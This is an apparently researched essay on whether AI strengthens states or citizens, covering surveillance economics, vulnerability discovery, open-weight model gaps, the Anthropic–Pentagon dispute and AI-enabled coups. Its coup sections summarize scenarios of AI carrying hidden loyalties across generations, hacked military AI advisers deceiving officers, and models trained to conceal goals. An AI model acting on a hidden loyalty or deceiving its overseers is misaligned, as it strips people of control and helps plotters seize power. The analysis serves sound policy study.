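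Companies also risk more by exposing some governments than others. None of the surveillance operations in Anthropic's report involved a US agency, which could mean that Anthropic found no such abuse, or that US agencies used other systems. A company that revealed its own government's misuse of a model might lose contracts or face secrecy rules or retaliation. If the company stayed silent, the employees who discovered the abuse would have to decide whether to leak it, and their employer would have logs of who had opened the file.

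## Which side's capabilities grow faster?

A ministry and an organizer can often use the same AI model, so a better model doesn't automatically favor either of them. If both download the same open-weight model, the ministry can run it on the phone records of 25 million people, and the organizer on her own drafts and a few hundred messages from supporters. If the next version is twice as good at reading for the same price, both benefit, but the ministry has much more for it to read. Which side's capabilities grow faster depends on what each can add to the model and how easily the other can respond.

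### The search for software flaws

Some military scholars have treated the offense-defense balance as a fixed ratio. If an attacker needs $3 million to beat $1 million of defense, $6 million should beat $2 million. *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) argues that the ratio can change as both sides spend more. A wall along half a border stops few invaders, because they can go around it, but a wall twice as long may stop nearly all of them.

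They apply the idea to zero-days. Suppose a program has N flaws, of which the attacker finds A and the defender finds D, both searching at random. The attacker can use only the flaws that the defender hasn't found and fixed, so the expected number of usable flaws is

A × (1 − D/N).

More searching by both sides helps attackers at first and defenders later. If the program has 100 flaws and each side finds 10, the attacker can expect 9 usable ones. If each side finds 50, the attacker can expect 25, but if each finds 90, the number falls back to 9, and if each finds all 100, the attacker has none. An attacker who searches twice as hard as the defender can expect up to 50 usable flaws at the peak, but also ends up with none.

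The model assumes that the two sides' discoveries are unrelated and that nobody adds new flaws. If both sides use similar AI tools, they will probably find many of the same flaws, which helps the defender. New flaws help the attacker. Suppose developers add b flaws with each version of a program, then find and fix a share f of all the flaws present. The number left over settles at

b × (1 − f) / f.

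If each version of a program adds 100 flaws and developers fix half of all those present, the number left settles at 100 over many versions. If they fix 90 percent, it settles at about 11. If developers who rely on AI to write code added three times as many flaws, fixing 90 percent would leave about 33.

Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* reports that Claude Opus 4.6 led to fixes for 22 security flaws in version 148 of its Firefox browser. Two versions later, Mozilla fixed 271 flaws found by the stronger Claude Mythos Preview. The company argues that attackers used to have an advantage because they could spend months of expert work looking for one flaw that automated tools had missed, and that they lose this advantage if AI makes every flaw easy to find. Mozilla writes that "the defects are finite" and that defenders can finally find them all.

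The jump from 22 to 271 shows how many flaws the earlier model missed, but not how many remain. Mozilla also warns that AI-written code could become too complex for people to understand, and that its flaws could multiply faster than anyone can find them. Mozilla's optimism will be easier to judge after several more versions. If it is justified, each new model should find fewer old flaws than the last.

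### Why surveillance is different

Garfinkel and Dafoe give four conditions that together produce this shift from offense to defense. The defender leaves gaps when investment is low, and the attacker can gain something from a single gap. Fully covering a point stops the attack there, and a defender who invests enough can cover every point.

Surveillance usually doesn't meet the last condition. To stay unnoticed, an organizer would have to hide every trace she leaves, including her posts, trips, purchases and calls. She leaves new traces every day, her friends post photos of her, and she can't delete the records her phone company holds. Software updates can't fix this, because most of the traces come from ordinary life, not from software bugs.

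A closer comparison is Garfinkel and Dafoe's model of a warship firing missiles to stop incoming ones. Each defensive missile has some chance of missing, and the ship can't fill the sky with them because they would hit one another. If both sides fire ten times as many missiles, ten times as many get through. Garfinkel and Dafoe don't discuss surveillance, but their formula fits it fairly well. Let A be the number of traces a ministry can examine, Q the chance that an unprotected trace reveals something useful, P the chance that a precaution hides it, and r the number of precautions per trace. The expected number of revealing traces is

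Q × A × (1 − P)^r.

Suppose the ministry can examine 1,000 of the organizer's traces, and one in ten would be revealing if left unprotected. She takes one precaution with each trace, and it works 90 percent of the time, so about 10 revealing traces get through. If AI lets the ministry examine 10,000 traces, about 100 get through. To get back to 10, she needs two independent precautions for every trace, or 20,000 in all instead of 1,000. Her work has grown twentyfold while the ministry's has grown tenfold, and the ministry has software to do its share.

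This comparison leaves out some limits on the state. Once the ministry knows who the organizer is, another hundred photographs of her add little. Examining more people also produces more false alarms, which is the calibration dilemma again. And some kinds of trace do resemble software flaws, in that one fix can deal with many of them. End-to-end encryption hides the content of everyone's messages from the network, so the organizer doesn't need a separate precaution for each message.

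The same formula works in citizens' favor when the state has something to hide. Police who beat people in a crowded street can't cover every phone camera, and each additional witness makes another recording likely. A government can conceal abuse much more easily in a closed prison, where it controls who enters and what they carry.

### Comparing the arenas

The table compares what one more target, post, phone or document costs each side. The prices come from tests and sales in different years, and the delays are rough judgments, so the table is better for comparing kinds of cost than for ranking the arenas exactly.

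| Arena | Marginal cost to the state | Marginal cost to citizens | Does one fix protect everyone? | Usual delay before a response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading posts and messages | Cents per person per year, plus officers to check alerts | Nothing for an encrypted app, constant care for public posts | Yes for private messages, no for public posts | Weeks for an app update |
| Recognizing faces | Almost nothing once cameras and software are in place | A mask, or staying home | No | Hours to find a mask, years to win in court |
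| Unmasking pseudonyms | A few dollars per correct name in easy tests | Care with every post | No | Too late for posts the state has already copied |
| Breaking encryption | Unknown, but probably beyond most governments | Almost nothing | Yes | Weeks for a large app, years for neglected systems |
| Hacking phones | About $115,000 per phone in 2016 | An update, or a newer phone | Yes, if the phone still gets updates | Days or weeks once someone reports the flaw |
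| Hacking public offices | $168 for a typical run in one test | Staff time at each office | Only where offices share defenses | Weeks or months |
| Infiltrating groups | Part of one operator's time | Hours to check each newcomer | No | Unmeasured |
| Cutting the network | Lost business and public anger | Free for a mesh app, high for a satellite terminal | Partly, if a new tool gets around the block | Often longer than the shutdown |
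| Exposing abuse | Little to deny or fake evidence | Up to $6,000 to search 1.5 million pages, plus months of checking | Yes, since everyone can see a published report | Days for a video, months for an archive |

Citizens do best where a few experts can solve a problem once for everyone, because the cost per person falls as more people receive the fix. An app maker that spends $10 million on better encryption for 100 million users spends ten cents per user. The users don't have to understand the mathematics or even know that anything has changed.

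Protection that depends on individual care doesn't take less effort per person as more people need it. If a million people each spend an hour a week removing clues from their posts, that is equivalent to 25,000 full-time jobs. Many of those people will also be tired, rushed or unaware of the danger. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) makes a similar point about companies. A theory in which defenders eventually win depends on them investing in defense, and if they invest nothing, even a weak attacker has the advantage.

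On present evidence, governments are improving faster at reading text, identifying people and infiltrating groups. Citizens are keeping up, and may be improving faster, at protecting the content of messages and securing new phones.

The outcome can also depend on how quickly defenders respond. *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales* (2025) models a race between an attacker getting through layers of defense and a defender detecting the attack. In this model, a small change in their relative speed can matter as much as an exponential change in the number of attacks. Defenders can slow an attacker by limiting how fast data leaves a network, locking accounts, or requiring a person to approve risky actions. Companies can do all of this on their own servers, but citizens have no similar way to slow down police cameras.

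AI also gives defenders less time to fix flaws before others find out about them. Mozilla normally keeps detailed reports of flaws private for several months after fixing them, to protect people who are slow to update (*Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview*). Schneier (2026), in *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline*, quotes a developer whose AI agents found a flaw from little more than a rumor that it existed, before the public patch was available.

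### What the state adds

A government's most durable advantage is its legal power to demand data. Barez and colleagues describe India's Central Monitoring System, which lets the government tap communications without going through the phone company, so customers can't find out. They also cite British and French laws that allow bulk interception and let agencies keep data for up to five years, without letting oversight bodies inspect the raw records. Governments can also get data through private companies. Amazon's Ring, which makes doorbell cameras, had more than 1,300 partnerships with US police before it paused its system for police requests in 2024.

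AI makes governments' existing powers to demand records more valuable, because each new model can analyze the old records again. Activists can use the same models, but they can't demand a ministry's emails.

Money and computing power matter most for tasks that cover a whole population. Reading everyone's messages for $5,000 a day, the lowest price in the earlier example, would cost about $1.8 million a year, which is little for a ministry but a lot for a human rights group. But the group rarely needs to read that much, and small tasks are getting cheaper for everyone. In AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, one run of a simulated attack on a company network cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with the open-weight GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. DeepSeek's model didn't get as far as the others, but at that price a user could try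 it many times.

A lead in AI is also worth less once a task has become easy. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) argues that when a field approaches a ceiling on performance, its leaders have little advantage, and the result depends on whether the capability favors attack or defense. Translation may be close to such a ceiling. If a cheap model already translates a dissident's messages accurately, a government ministry will learn little more by using a better one, and the better model won't improve translations of the dissident's leaflets either. The ministry would then benefit from its larger collection of messages rather than from a stronger model.

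Only a few governments benefit from early access to strong models. The NSA's requests to AI companies show that the US government can learn about some discoveries before the public does. It may also be able to cut off everyone else's access to a model. ThreatCluster, a security news aggregator, lists a June 2026 headline from the German outlet Heise that the government had forced Anthropic to shut down Fable 5 and Mythos 5. It also lists a July report that Anthropic had redeployed Fable 5. Mali and Iran have no such power over American companies, but their security services got adequate results from publicly available models.

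### What citizens add

Large numbers help citizens most once they act in public. A government that can analyze a million faces in an afternoon still can't put a million people on trial. A larger group also has more witnesses, more volunteers to check videos and more programmers to inspect a privacy tool for flaws. But while a group is still planning in secret, each additional member is another person who might expose it.

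Open tools let citizens build on one another's work. Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, used the open-weight model GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke into it in July 2026, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. But a critic in the same article says attackers move faster than most defenders, since a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, which is too fast for a hospital to match.

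Tools meant to fool surveillance software are less dependable than tools that keep data away from it. Barez and colleagues acknowledge that the face-scrambling tools they favor can stop working when the surveillance company updates its model. The wearer may not find out until the police arrive. Encryption doesn't have this problem, because a better language model still can't read a message without the key.

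Citizens' strongest allies are probably the companies that make their phones, browsers and messaging apps. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 4.6 found 22 flaws in Firefox and that Mozilla rated 14 of them highly severe, almost a fifth as many highly severe flaws as it fixed in all of 2025. Mozilla sent the fixes to hundreds of millions of people.

That help depends on the company remaining willing and free to give it. Under government pressure, Apple withdrew its strongest backup protection from British users and removed ICEBlock from its store. Because a single company can protect all its users at once, a government that controls the company can also expose them all.

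### How far behind are open-weight models?

Open-weight models reduce the advantage of whoever has the best closed models, but they still trail those models by months. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) counts how many days earlier the best closed models reached the same scores as open-weight ones. On December 3, 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind and Amazon's Ergo was 177. In May, the research group Epoch AI estimated that the gap had averaged four months since January on its general index of capability.

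The gap is longer for hacking. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reports a gap of six to seven months for GLM-5.3, the leading open-weight model on Epoch's hacking index in October. In the summer, AISI estimated a gap of four to seven months for GLM-5.2, narrower than in 2025. CAISI, a US government body that tests AI models, found GLM-5.2 significantly less capable at hacking than the strongest closed American models.

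These figures may understate how far behind open models are. *How far behind are open models?* compared 17 tests and found a gap of four to six months on those with public questions, but eight to ten months on those with private ones. Developers may have trained their models on the public questions or on similar material. All these comparisons also leave out unreleased models, such as the ones that found the weaknesses in encryption.

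Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates that open models are about 4.4 months behind closed models in the length of task they can complete, and that this length doubles every 5.5 months for closed models. Closed models can therefore handle tasks about 1.74 times as long (2^(4.4/5.5)). Mozilla also estimates that task length doubles faster for open models, every 3.9 months. If both rates continued, open models would catch up in about 11 months, but Mozilla, which favors open models, says that the gap resets with each round of releases.

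The main benefit for citizens is the privacy of running a model on their own computers. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* includes an August 2025 finding that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card match the best models within a year. The largest open models generally need expensive servers, so a ministry can often run a newer and stronger open model than an organizer can.

The same privacy also protects the ministry. AISI points out that once a company releases a model's files, it can no longer monitor users, ban them or withdraw the model, and that anyone can remove the safeguards. Mali's Lakana 360 kept running after Anthropic banned it for this reason. Anthropic tested open-weight models on simulated intelligence work and found that they typically performed between its mid-range Sonnet models and its strongest, Mythos-class ones. The operators it caught had been using Haiku,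 Sonnet and Opus models, so some could probably switch to an open model with little loss of quality.

Attackers can also use open models to exploit the shared fixes that citizens rely on. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that GLM-5.3 had turned Firefox fixes into working attacks for six versions of the browser, at roughly $1,000 each. Mozilla had published the fixes but hadn't yet delivered them to users. Such an attack requires one click from the victim and stops working when the update arrives, but a small police force could afford it.

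Restricting open models would probably hurt citizens more than the security services that already use them. Washington debated a ban in the summer of 2026 and decided against it, according to Mozilla. A ban wouldn't delete the copies ministries have downloaded, though it might slow their access to stronger models. It would also push journalists and organizers back to companies that a court can order to keep their conversations.

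### Three answers

The first argument that AI favors the state is that governments can compel people and companies to hand over records, keep them for years and analyze them again with every new model. Even if citizens could download open models as good as the government's, they would not have its phone records, cameras or officers. They also leave new traces faster than they can hide them. This argument would be much weaker if the cost of each correct identification stopped falling as models improved. Researchers could test this by repeating the deanonymization experiments every year on people who use the best protections available to the public. If recall fell each year while precision stayed the same, the defenses would be improving faster than the attacks.

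The case for citizens is that the most intrusive surveillance depends on flaws that someone can fix. AI finds flaws in phones, companies send the fixes to everyone, and encryption forces a government to break into people's devices one at a time. A government may know who is angry and still be unable to learn their plans or stop a very large crowd. If this is right, breaking into an up-to-date phone should become more expensive, and each new AI model should find fewer old flaws in mature software. A steady fall in the price of phone attacks would be strong evidence against this view. It would also be strong evidence against it if every new model kept finding hundreds of serious flaws in Firefox for several more years, because the supply of flaws would then not be running out.

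Others think AI doesn't generally favor either side. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that developing AI for defense can also speed up offense and shift the balance in unpredictable ways. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) adds that "offense-defense balance" can refer to spending, damage, difficulty or the temptation to attack, and that asking who is ahead is less useful than asking how to strengthen defense. The best version of this view is that the same technology will help the state much more in countries where officials can collect data freely than in those where courts, companies and voters can stop them.

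That prediction would look wrong if governments that bought similar AI systems reduced protest by similar amounts, whatever their courts and laws, because the technology would then matter more than the institutions around it. Nobody has yet made that comparison across countries, and the strongest study of facial recognition and unrest covers only China.

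## What does the balance mean for a seizure of power from within?

Someone who seizes power from within already holds part of it. A president may ignore the constitution, or generals may arrest the cabinet, but they succeed only if the rest of the state obeys or at least stands aside. Soldiers, judges and officials therefore matter as much as crowds do, and they often have to choose a side before they know what their colleagues will do.

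Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, examines how AI could let a plotter do without these people's cooperation. Forethought is a research group that studies the consequences of advanced AI. The report is about systems that beat top human experts at skills such as hacking, weapons design and political strategy. All three dangers it describes depend on AI much more capable than what existed when it was published in April 2025.

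### Three ways AI could help a plotter

One danger is an AI staff loyal to a single leader. A leader who replaced officials and soldiers with AI could insist that developers train it to obey them. In many countries the head of state is the formal commander of the armed forces, and so could ask for this openly. In one of Forethought's scenarios, a government rushes robot soldiers into service during a crisis with a rival power. Their developers train them to follow both the law and the head of state but don't specify which takes priority, so the robots sometimes carry out illegal orders.

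AI could also have a hidden loyalty, passing every test while serving someone outside the chain of command. Forethought thinks the head of an AI company is best placed to arrange this. The executive could replace the company's engineers with obedient AI, then order it to build a hidden loyalty into the next generation of models. Each generation would pass the loyalty on to the next, until the military bought one of these models to run its drones. Researchers have already trained models to hide a goal until they can act on it, though Forethought judged in 2025 that such deception was basic and easy to detect.

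The remaining danger is that a few executives or officials get exclusive access to the strongest models. Something like this has already happened on a small scale, since only a few companies and governments know the details of the encryption weaknesses that unreleased models found in the autumn of 2026. Forethought worries about a much larger gap, in which one person directs millions of AI workers that nobody else can match.

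Surveillance matters most in Forethought's scenario of a gradual takeover. In this scenario, a head of state uses AI to watch the population and prosecute opponents selectively, then secretly attacks the country's own infrastructure, blames a foreign power and declares an emergency. Selective prosecution could be the easiest part. Governments have many legal powers that they seldom use because they lack the staff. With cheap AI labor, a ruler could check every opponent's taxes and permits while leaving supporters alone, and each case might be legal.

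Hacking matters more in the sudden takeovers. In one, a president with exclusive access to hacking tools disables some of the army's robots and uses the rest to impose martial law. In another, a few officers hack the AI adviser that most of the military relies on, so that it tells everyone at once that the coup has broad support and has already succeeded.

That trick could work because officers face the same problem as protesters. The political scientist Naunihal Singh argued in *Seizing Power* (2014) that a coup is a coordination game, in which most officers want to end up on the winning side and avoid fighting one another. Plotters have traditionally seized the radio station so that everyone hears them claim victory. A hacked adviser might be more convincing because each officer already trusts it, but the plan works only if officers have stopped checking with one another, since a few phone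 calls to other bases could expose the lie.

Forethought adds that if one company's AI designs most military systems in a hurry, those systems may all share the same flaws. Shared software helps citizens who use phones and browsers because one fix protects everyone, but in an automated army it would also mean that one undiscovered flaw could give a plotter control of most of the force.

These scenarios describe how a takeover could happen but don't estimate how likely it is. Of the capabilities they require, hacking skill is closest to the level needed, as the Zero Energy test showed. Robot armies are further off, so for now a plotter still has to persuade a great many people.

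### Slow and sudden seizures

Forethought counts more than 200 successful coups between 1950 and 2010. Coups have since become less common, while concern has grown about autocratization, the slower route to power.

A leader taking the slow route needs to keep winning elections, or appear to, while weakening the courts, the press and the opposition. Surveillance and hacking can help such a leader for years. In Poland, Citizen Lab found that someone had used Pegasus spyware to hack Krzysztof Brejza's phone 33 times between April and October 2019, while he was running the main opposition party's election campaign. State television then broadcast doctored versions of messages from the phone. The governing party won that election, but there was time afterward for investigators to find the spyware, for journalists to report it and for voters to react. The opposition and its allies won a majority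 in October 2023.

Citizens' slower tools can therefore work against autocratization. Reporters can have months to study a leaked archive, courts can have time to finish a two-year case, and software companies can repair the flaws that spyware relies on. But the ruler also benefits from the time. Each captured court makes the next abuse harder to challenge, and the state can use each new AI model to search the records it has already collected. When the takeover is gradual, people also have no obvious day to protest. If a government takes over the electoral commission in March and a television station in October, many people may be alarmed without knowing that others are too.

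A sudden coup solves that problem for its opponents but leaves them only hours to act. On the night of December 3, 2024, President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea declared martial law and sent troops to the National Assembly. The opposition leader, Lee Jae-myung, livestreamed his journey there and asked people to come. Crowds gathered outside, many soldiers were reluctant to use force, and 190 lawmakers got into the chamber. About two and a half hours after the declaration, they voted unanimously to end martial law, and Yoon gave in before dawn.

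The people in that crowd needed working phones, an internet connection, and a reason to believe that others were coming. They had no time to authenticate a leak or wait for a software update. Even a one-night shutdown could have made a large difference. Mesh apps would have helped people already outside the parliament, but they probably would not have brought many people there.

Location data could also have changed the outcome. Hong Jang-won, then the deputy head of South Korea's intelligence service, testified that the military's counterintelligence chief asked him that night for help locating politicians to arrest. Hong says he did not provide it. With a system like Mali's Lakana 360, the plotters could have located the politicians' phones themselves, and the lawmakers might not have reached the chamber.

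Before a coup begins, its success depends mostly on whether someone discovers it. A large plot, like a large protest group, is more likely to include someone who gives it away, and AI that takes over planning, communications and hacking would let plotters recruit fewer people. Surveillance can also help the intended victims, but only if they control it. A security service that watches army officers may protect an elected president from a general, but if the president is the plotter, it can warn the president which officers are likely to resist.

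### When machines carry out the orders

Exposing abuse and holding mass protests work partly by making people refuse orders. In 1989, East Germany's secret police, the Stasi, had about 91,000 staff and 189,000 informers, one of the densest surveillance networks in history. On October 9 of that year, about 70,000 people marched through Leipzig. The government did not lack information, and it had assembled police and troops, but they did not attack. The Berlin Wall opened a month later. In Iran in January 2026, by contrast, enough men were willing to shoot protesters.

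If machines replaced those police and troops, a march would be much less effective, because no one facing the crowd would recognize a neighbor or worry about a trial under the next government. Similarly, Forethought argues that strikes could fail because a ruler could replace the strikers with AI workers. It also compares AI to oil. Governments that rely on oil money tend to become less accountable because they depend less on taxing their citizens, and taxes on AI companies could have the same effect.

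A plotter may not need to replace everyone. Suppose that holding the capital takes a share q of the security forces. Machines that always obey make up a share m of those forces, and a share f of the human members obey. The plotter has enough when

m + (1 − m)f ≥ q.

If q is 30 percent and there are no machines, 30 percent of the soldiers and police have to obey. If machines make up 20 percent of the forces, only 12.5 percent of the soldiers and police have to. Once machines make up 30 percent, the plotter doesn't need any of them.

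This weakens the most common reply, that full replacement is nowhere near. Full replacement is indeed far off, which is the main reason the argument doesn't describe any country today, and even Mali's platform needs officers to make an arrest. But the danger would begin well before the last soldier left, especially if a ruler's personal guard was automated first. The formula also leaves out people who fight back. Forethought points out that a few battalions have been enough for past coups when the plotters could stop other forces from intervening, and those other forces would still be largely human.

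Economies also need people, who can resist a coup by refusing to work. In the Kapp Putsch of March 1920, right-wing troops seized Berlin, but civil servants refused to carry out the new leaders' orders and millions of workers went on strike. The coup collapsed within days. AI could already make a strike by translators or clerks easier to withstand, but a government without nurses, electricians or dockworkers would soon be in trouble. These workers' bargaining power will probably last longer than that of office staff, though cheap and capable robots would reduce it too.

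Elites can also turn on one another. In *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule* (2012), Milan Svolik studied 303 authoritarian leaders who lost power by unconstitutional means between 1946 and 2008. Insiders removed 205 of them in coups, and popular uprisings removed only 32. A general who helps a ruler automate the army helps make generals unnecessary. Forethought expects that a successful plotter could later replace even close allies, so allies who foresee this have a strong reason to resist early.

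Elites have to talk to one another before they can act, and AI makes that riskier. A ruler could pay almost nothing to have a model read everything that 500 senior officials write. Rare targets are also much less of a problem than in a search of the whole population, because disloyalty is more common among people with a chance of taking power, and a ruler can investigate each of them thoroughly. Elites therefore have the best chance of stopping automation at the beginning, but each step still looks harmless then, and they have the least reason to take a risk.

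### Can a company refuse?

As AI takes over work that officials once did, the companies that supply it could refuse some of the requests that officials used to refuse. A dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon has tested this.

According to the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), US defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024 under terms that always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In the fall of 2025, the Pentagon told Anthropic to remove all its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept those two prohibitions. It argued that Claude was not reliable enough to control lethal weapons, and that existing law was not written for what AI can do with data on Americans.

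On February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to agree. Otherwise, he said, the Pentagon would either label the company a "supply chain risk" or use the Defense Production Act, a law for securing essential supplies, to force it to provide Claude without limits. Anthropic refused. On February 27, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with it. The Pentagon formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk in early March.

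The government's case begins with democratic control. Voters choose the president and Congress writes the laws, but nobody elected Anthropic. Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict* quotes Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, as saying that military authority belongs to the commander-in-chief and the Pentagon, "not a tech company". A Pentagon official also testified that Anthropic had wanted the military to call it in real time for an exception to one of its limits. A commander under attack could hardly wait for an answer. Even someone who admires Anthropic's two limits might not want every supplier to be able to impose its own.

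Anthropic replied that its limits were contract terms rather than technical controls. Once it delivers a model to the Pentagon, it can't see what users ask, change how the model behaves or turn it off. It had offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. The government was free to stop buying Claude, but in Anthropic's view it could not punish the company for disagreeing in public.

On August 27, Judge Rita Lin of the Northern District of California largely agreed. She ruled that the measures were unlawful retaliation for Anthropic's criticism, that the company should have had a hearing first, and that it did not fit the law's definition of a supply chain risk. By then the government had stopped relying on its claim that Anthropic could interfere with Claude during an operation, and argued instead that the company might supply a poisoned update. Lin also found the government's behavior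 hard to reconcile with real fear. The day after the designation, a senior official emailed Anthropic that the two sides were "very close" to a deal, and agencies later discussed using the company's newer model, Mythos.

A month later, on September 25, the D.C. Circuit reached the opposite result in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), upholding a parallel designation by two votes to one. The majority emphasized that Anthropic trains restrictions into Claude itself, which had stopped it more than once from doing what government users asked. A dispute over whether the contract allowed Claude's use in a military operation overseas had also left the Pentagon unsure whether it would perform when needed. The majority held that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential contract term, not for its opinions.

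The two rulings conflict partly because they apply different laws. The law in the California case covers the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or "otherwise subvert" a system. The law in the Washington case covers "any person" who may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product, and that wording is easier to apply to an American company that trains its model to decline certain tasks. The judges also disagreed about what had happened. Lin thought the government was punishing a critic, while the Washington majority thought it was acting as a customer and rejecting a supplier's terms.

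As of late November 2026, the Washington ruling stood, so the Pentagon could keep Claude out of its supply chain, while Lin's order barred the wider measures against Anthropic. Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on October 13 to rehear the case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. It argues that the ruling exposes companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (summarized in Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably take the case, because it has reversed three major pro-executive rulings since 2018. The government has said it will appeal Lin's decision (The Next Web, *US judge strikes down Pentagon blacklist of Anthropic as illegal retaliation*).

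The dispute shows that a large company can refuse and survive, at least while courts are independent. Anthropic told the California court that the measures could cost it billions of dollars in revenue in 2026, a threat that would make many smaller companies give in. Its refusal also split the elite. Retired military leaders, 149 former judges, and employees of its competitors OpenAI and Google filed briefs on its side.

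But one company's refusal doesn't prevent the use it objects to. Hegseth told Anthropic that the Pentagon had many other suppliers that had never raised such concerns, and OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon within hours of the break. Forethought recommends contract terms as a safeguard partly because a government can't change them alone. That was true, but the government could still change suppliers. Forethought also wants the military to buy AI from several companies, so that no single executive can plant a hidden loyalty throughout the armed forces. This also makes it easier for a government to replace any company that refuses.

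### What could make a takeover harder

If agencies needed a warrant for the data they now buy, an official would have to convince a judge before getting the location records of a protester or a rival politician. This would mainly slow autocratization. However, brokers would still have the data, and a government that had stopped obeying judges could quickly seize it, so a warrant rule protects people only while courts still have power. A limit on how long companies may keep location records would protect people better after a takeover, because the government could not seize records that had already been deleted.

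Governments can also keep databases separate. If tax, health and travel records sit in different agencies, someone who wants a full file on an opponent needs help from several offices, and any of them can refuse or report the request. This preserves some of the need for cooperation that AI otherwise removes. But linking records has benefits, such as catching people who claim the same payment twice. In March 2025 Trump ordered agencies to share more unclassified data, in the name of eliminating waste and fraud. Voters may see the savings every year but not notice the danger until it is too late to separate the records again. A narrower rule could let agencies check specific payments against one another without building a permanent file on each person.

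Giving defenders early access to powerful hacking models would shorten the time in which a few people can find flaws that nobody else knows about. Anthropic's Project Glasswing, announced in April 2026, made Mythos available for defensive work on important software. Forethought recommends using such models to secure AI companies, governments and essential infrastructure before releasing them widely, and having several people monitor their use. But attackers can use the same models to find flaws to exploit. The executive branch is likely to be among the first to get access, as it was with Mythos, and in a takeover from within it may be the attacker. To reduce that risk, companies would have to give courts, legislatures, election offices and phone makers access at the same time.

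Protected reporting channels would raise the chance that someone exposes a plot in time. They matter most inside AI companies, where only a few engineers may be able to notice a hidden loyalty in a model's training. Since January 2026, California has protected certain employees of large AI developers who report catastrophic risks, and has required the developers to offer an anonymous internal channel for those reports. But a channel can endanger the people who use it if the plotter controls whoever receives the reports. In January 2025 Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general, the officials who investigate misconduct inside federal agencies. A judge later found the dismissals unlawful but did not reinstate those who had sued. Employees would be safer if they could choose among several channels, including a legislature or a court, though even a day's delay might be too long once a coup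 is under way. Reporting channels also won't help if AI replaces the engineers who would use them.

Training AI to refuse unlawful orders addresses that last problem. If a model won't help plan a coup or plant a hidden loyalty, automation no longer removes every possible refusal. Forethought recommends training models to follow the law, testing them in many different scenarios, and keeping logs that show whether someone tried to get around the rules. The hardest part is deciding what is lawful when the president, the legislature and the courts disagree, as they probably would during a takeover. Whoever writes the model's rules in advance would gain a kind of veto over elected leaders. The Pentagon objected to such a veto, and the D.C. Circuit's majority counted Claude's built-in refusals among the reasons for excluding it.

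Forethought's proposal to divide control of military AI avoids part of that difficulty. Orders above a certain scale would need approval from several senior officials, and judges might have a veto, so the AI would not have to settle a constitutional dispute. Needing approval would slow a commander down in a real emergency, and a president could appoint loyalists to all those posts. But the president would have to do that in advance and in public, which would give opponents more warning than the few hours they had in Seoul.
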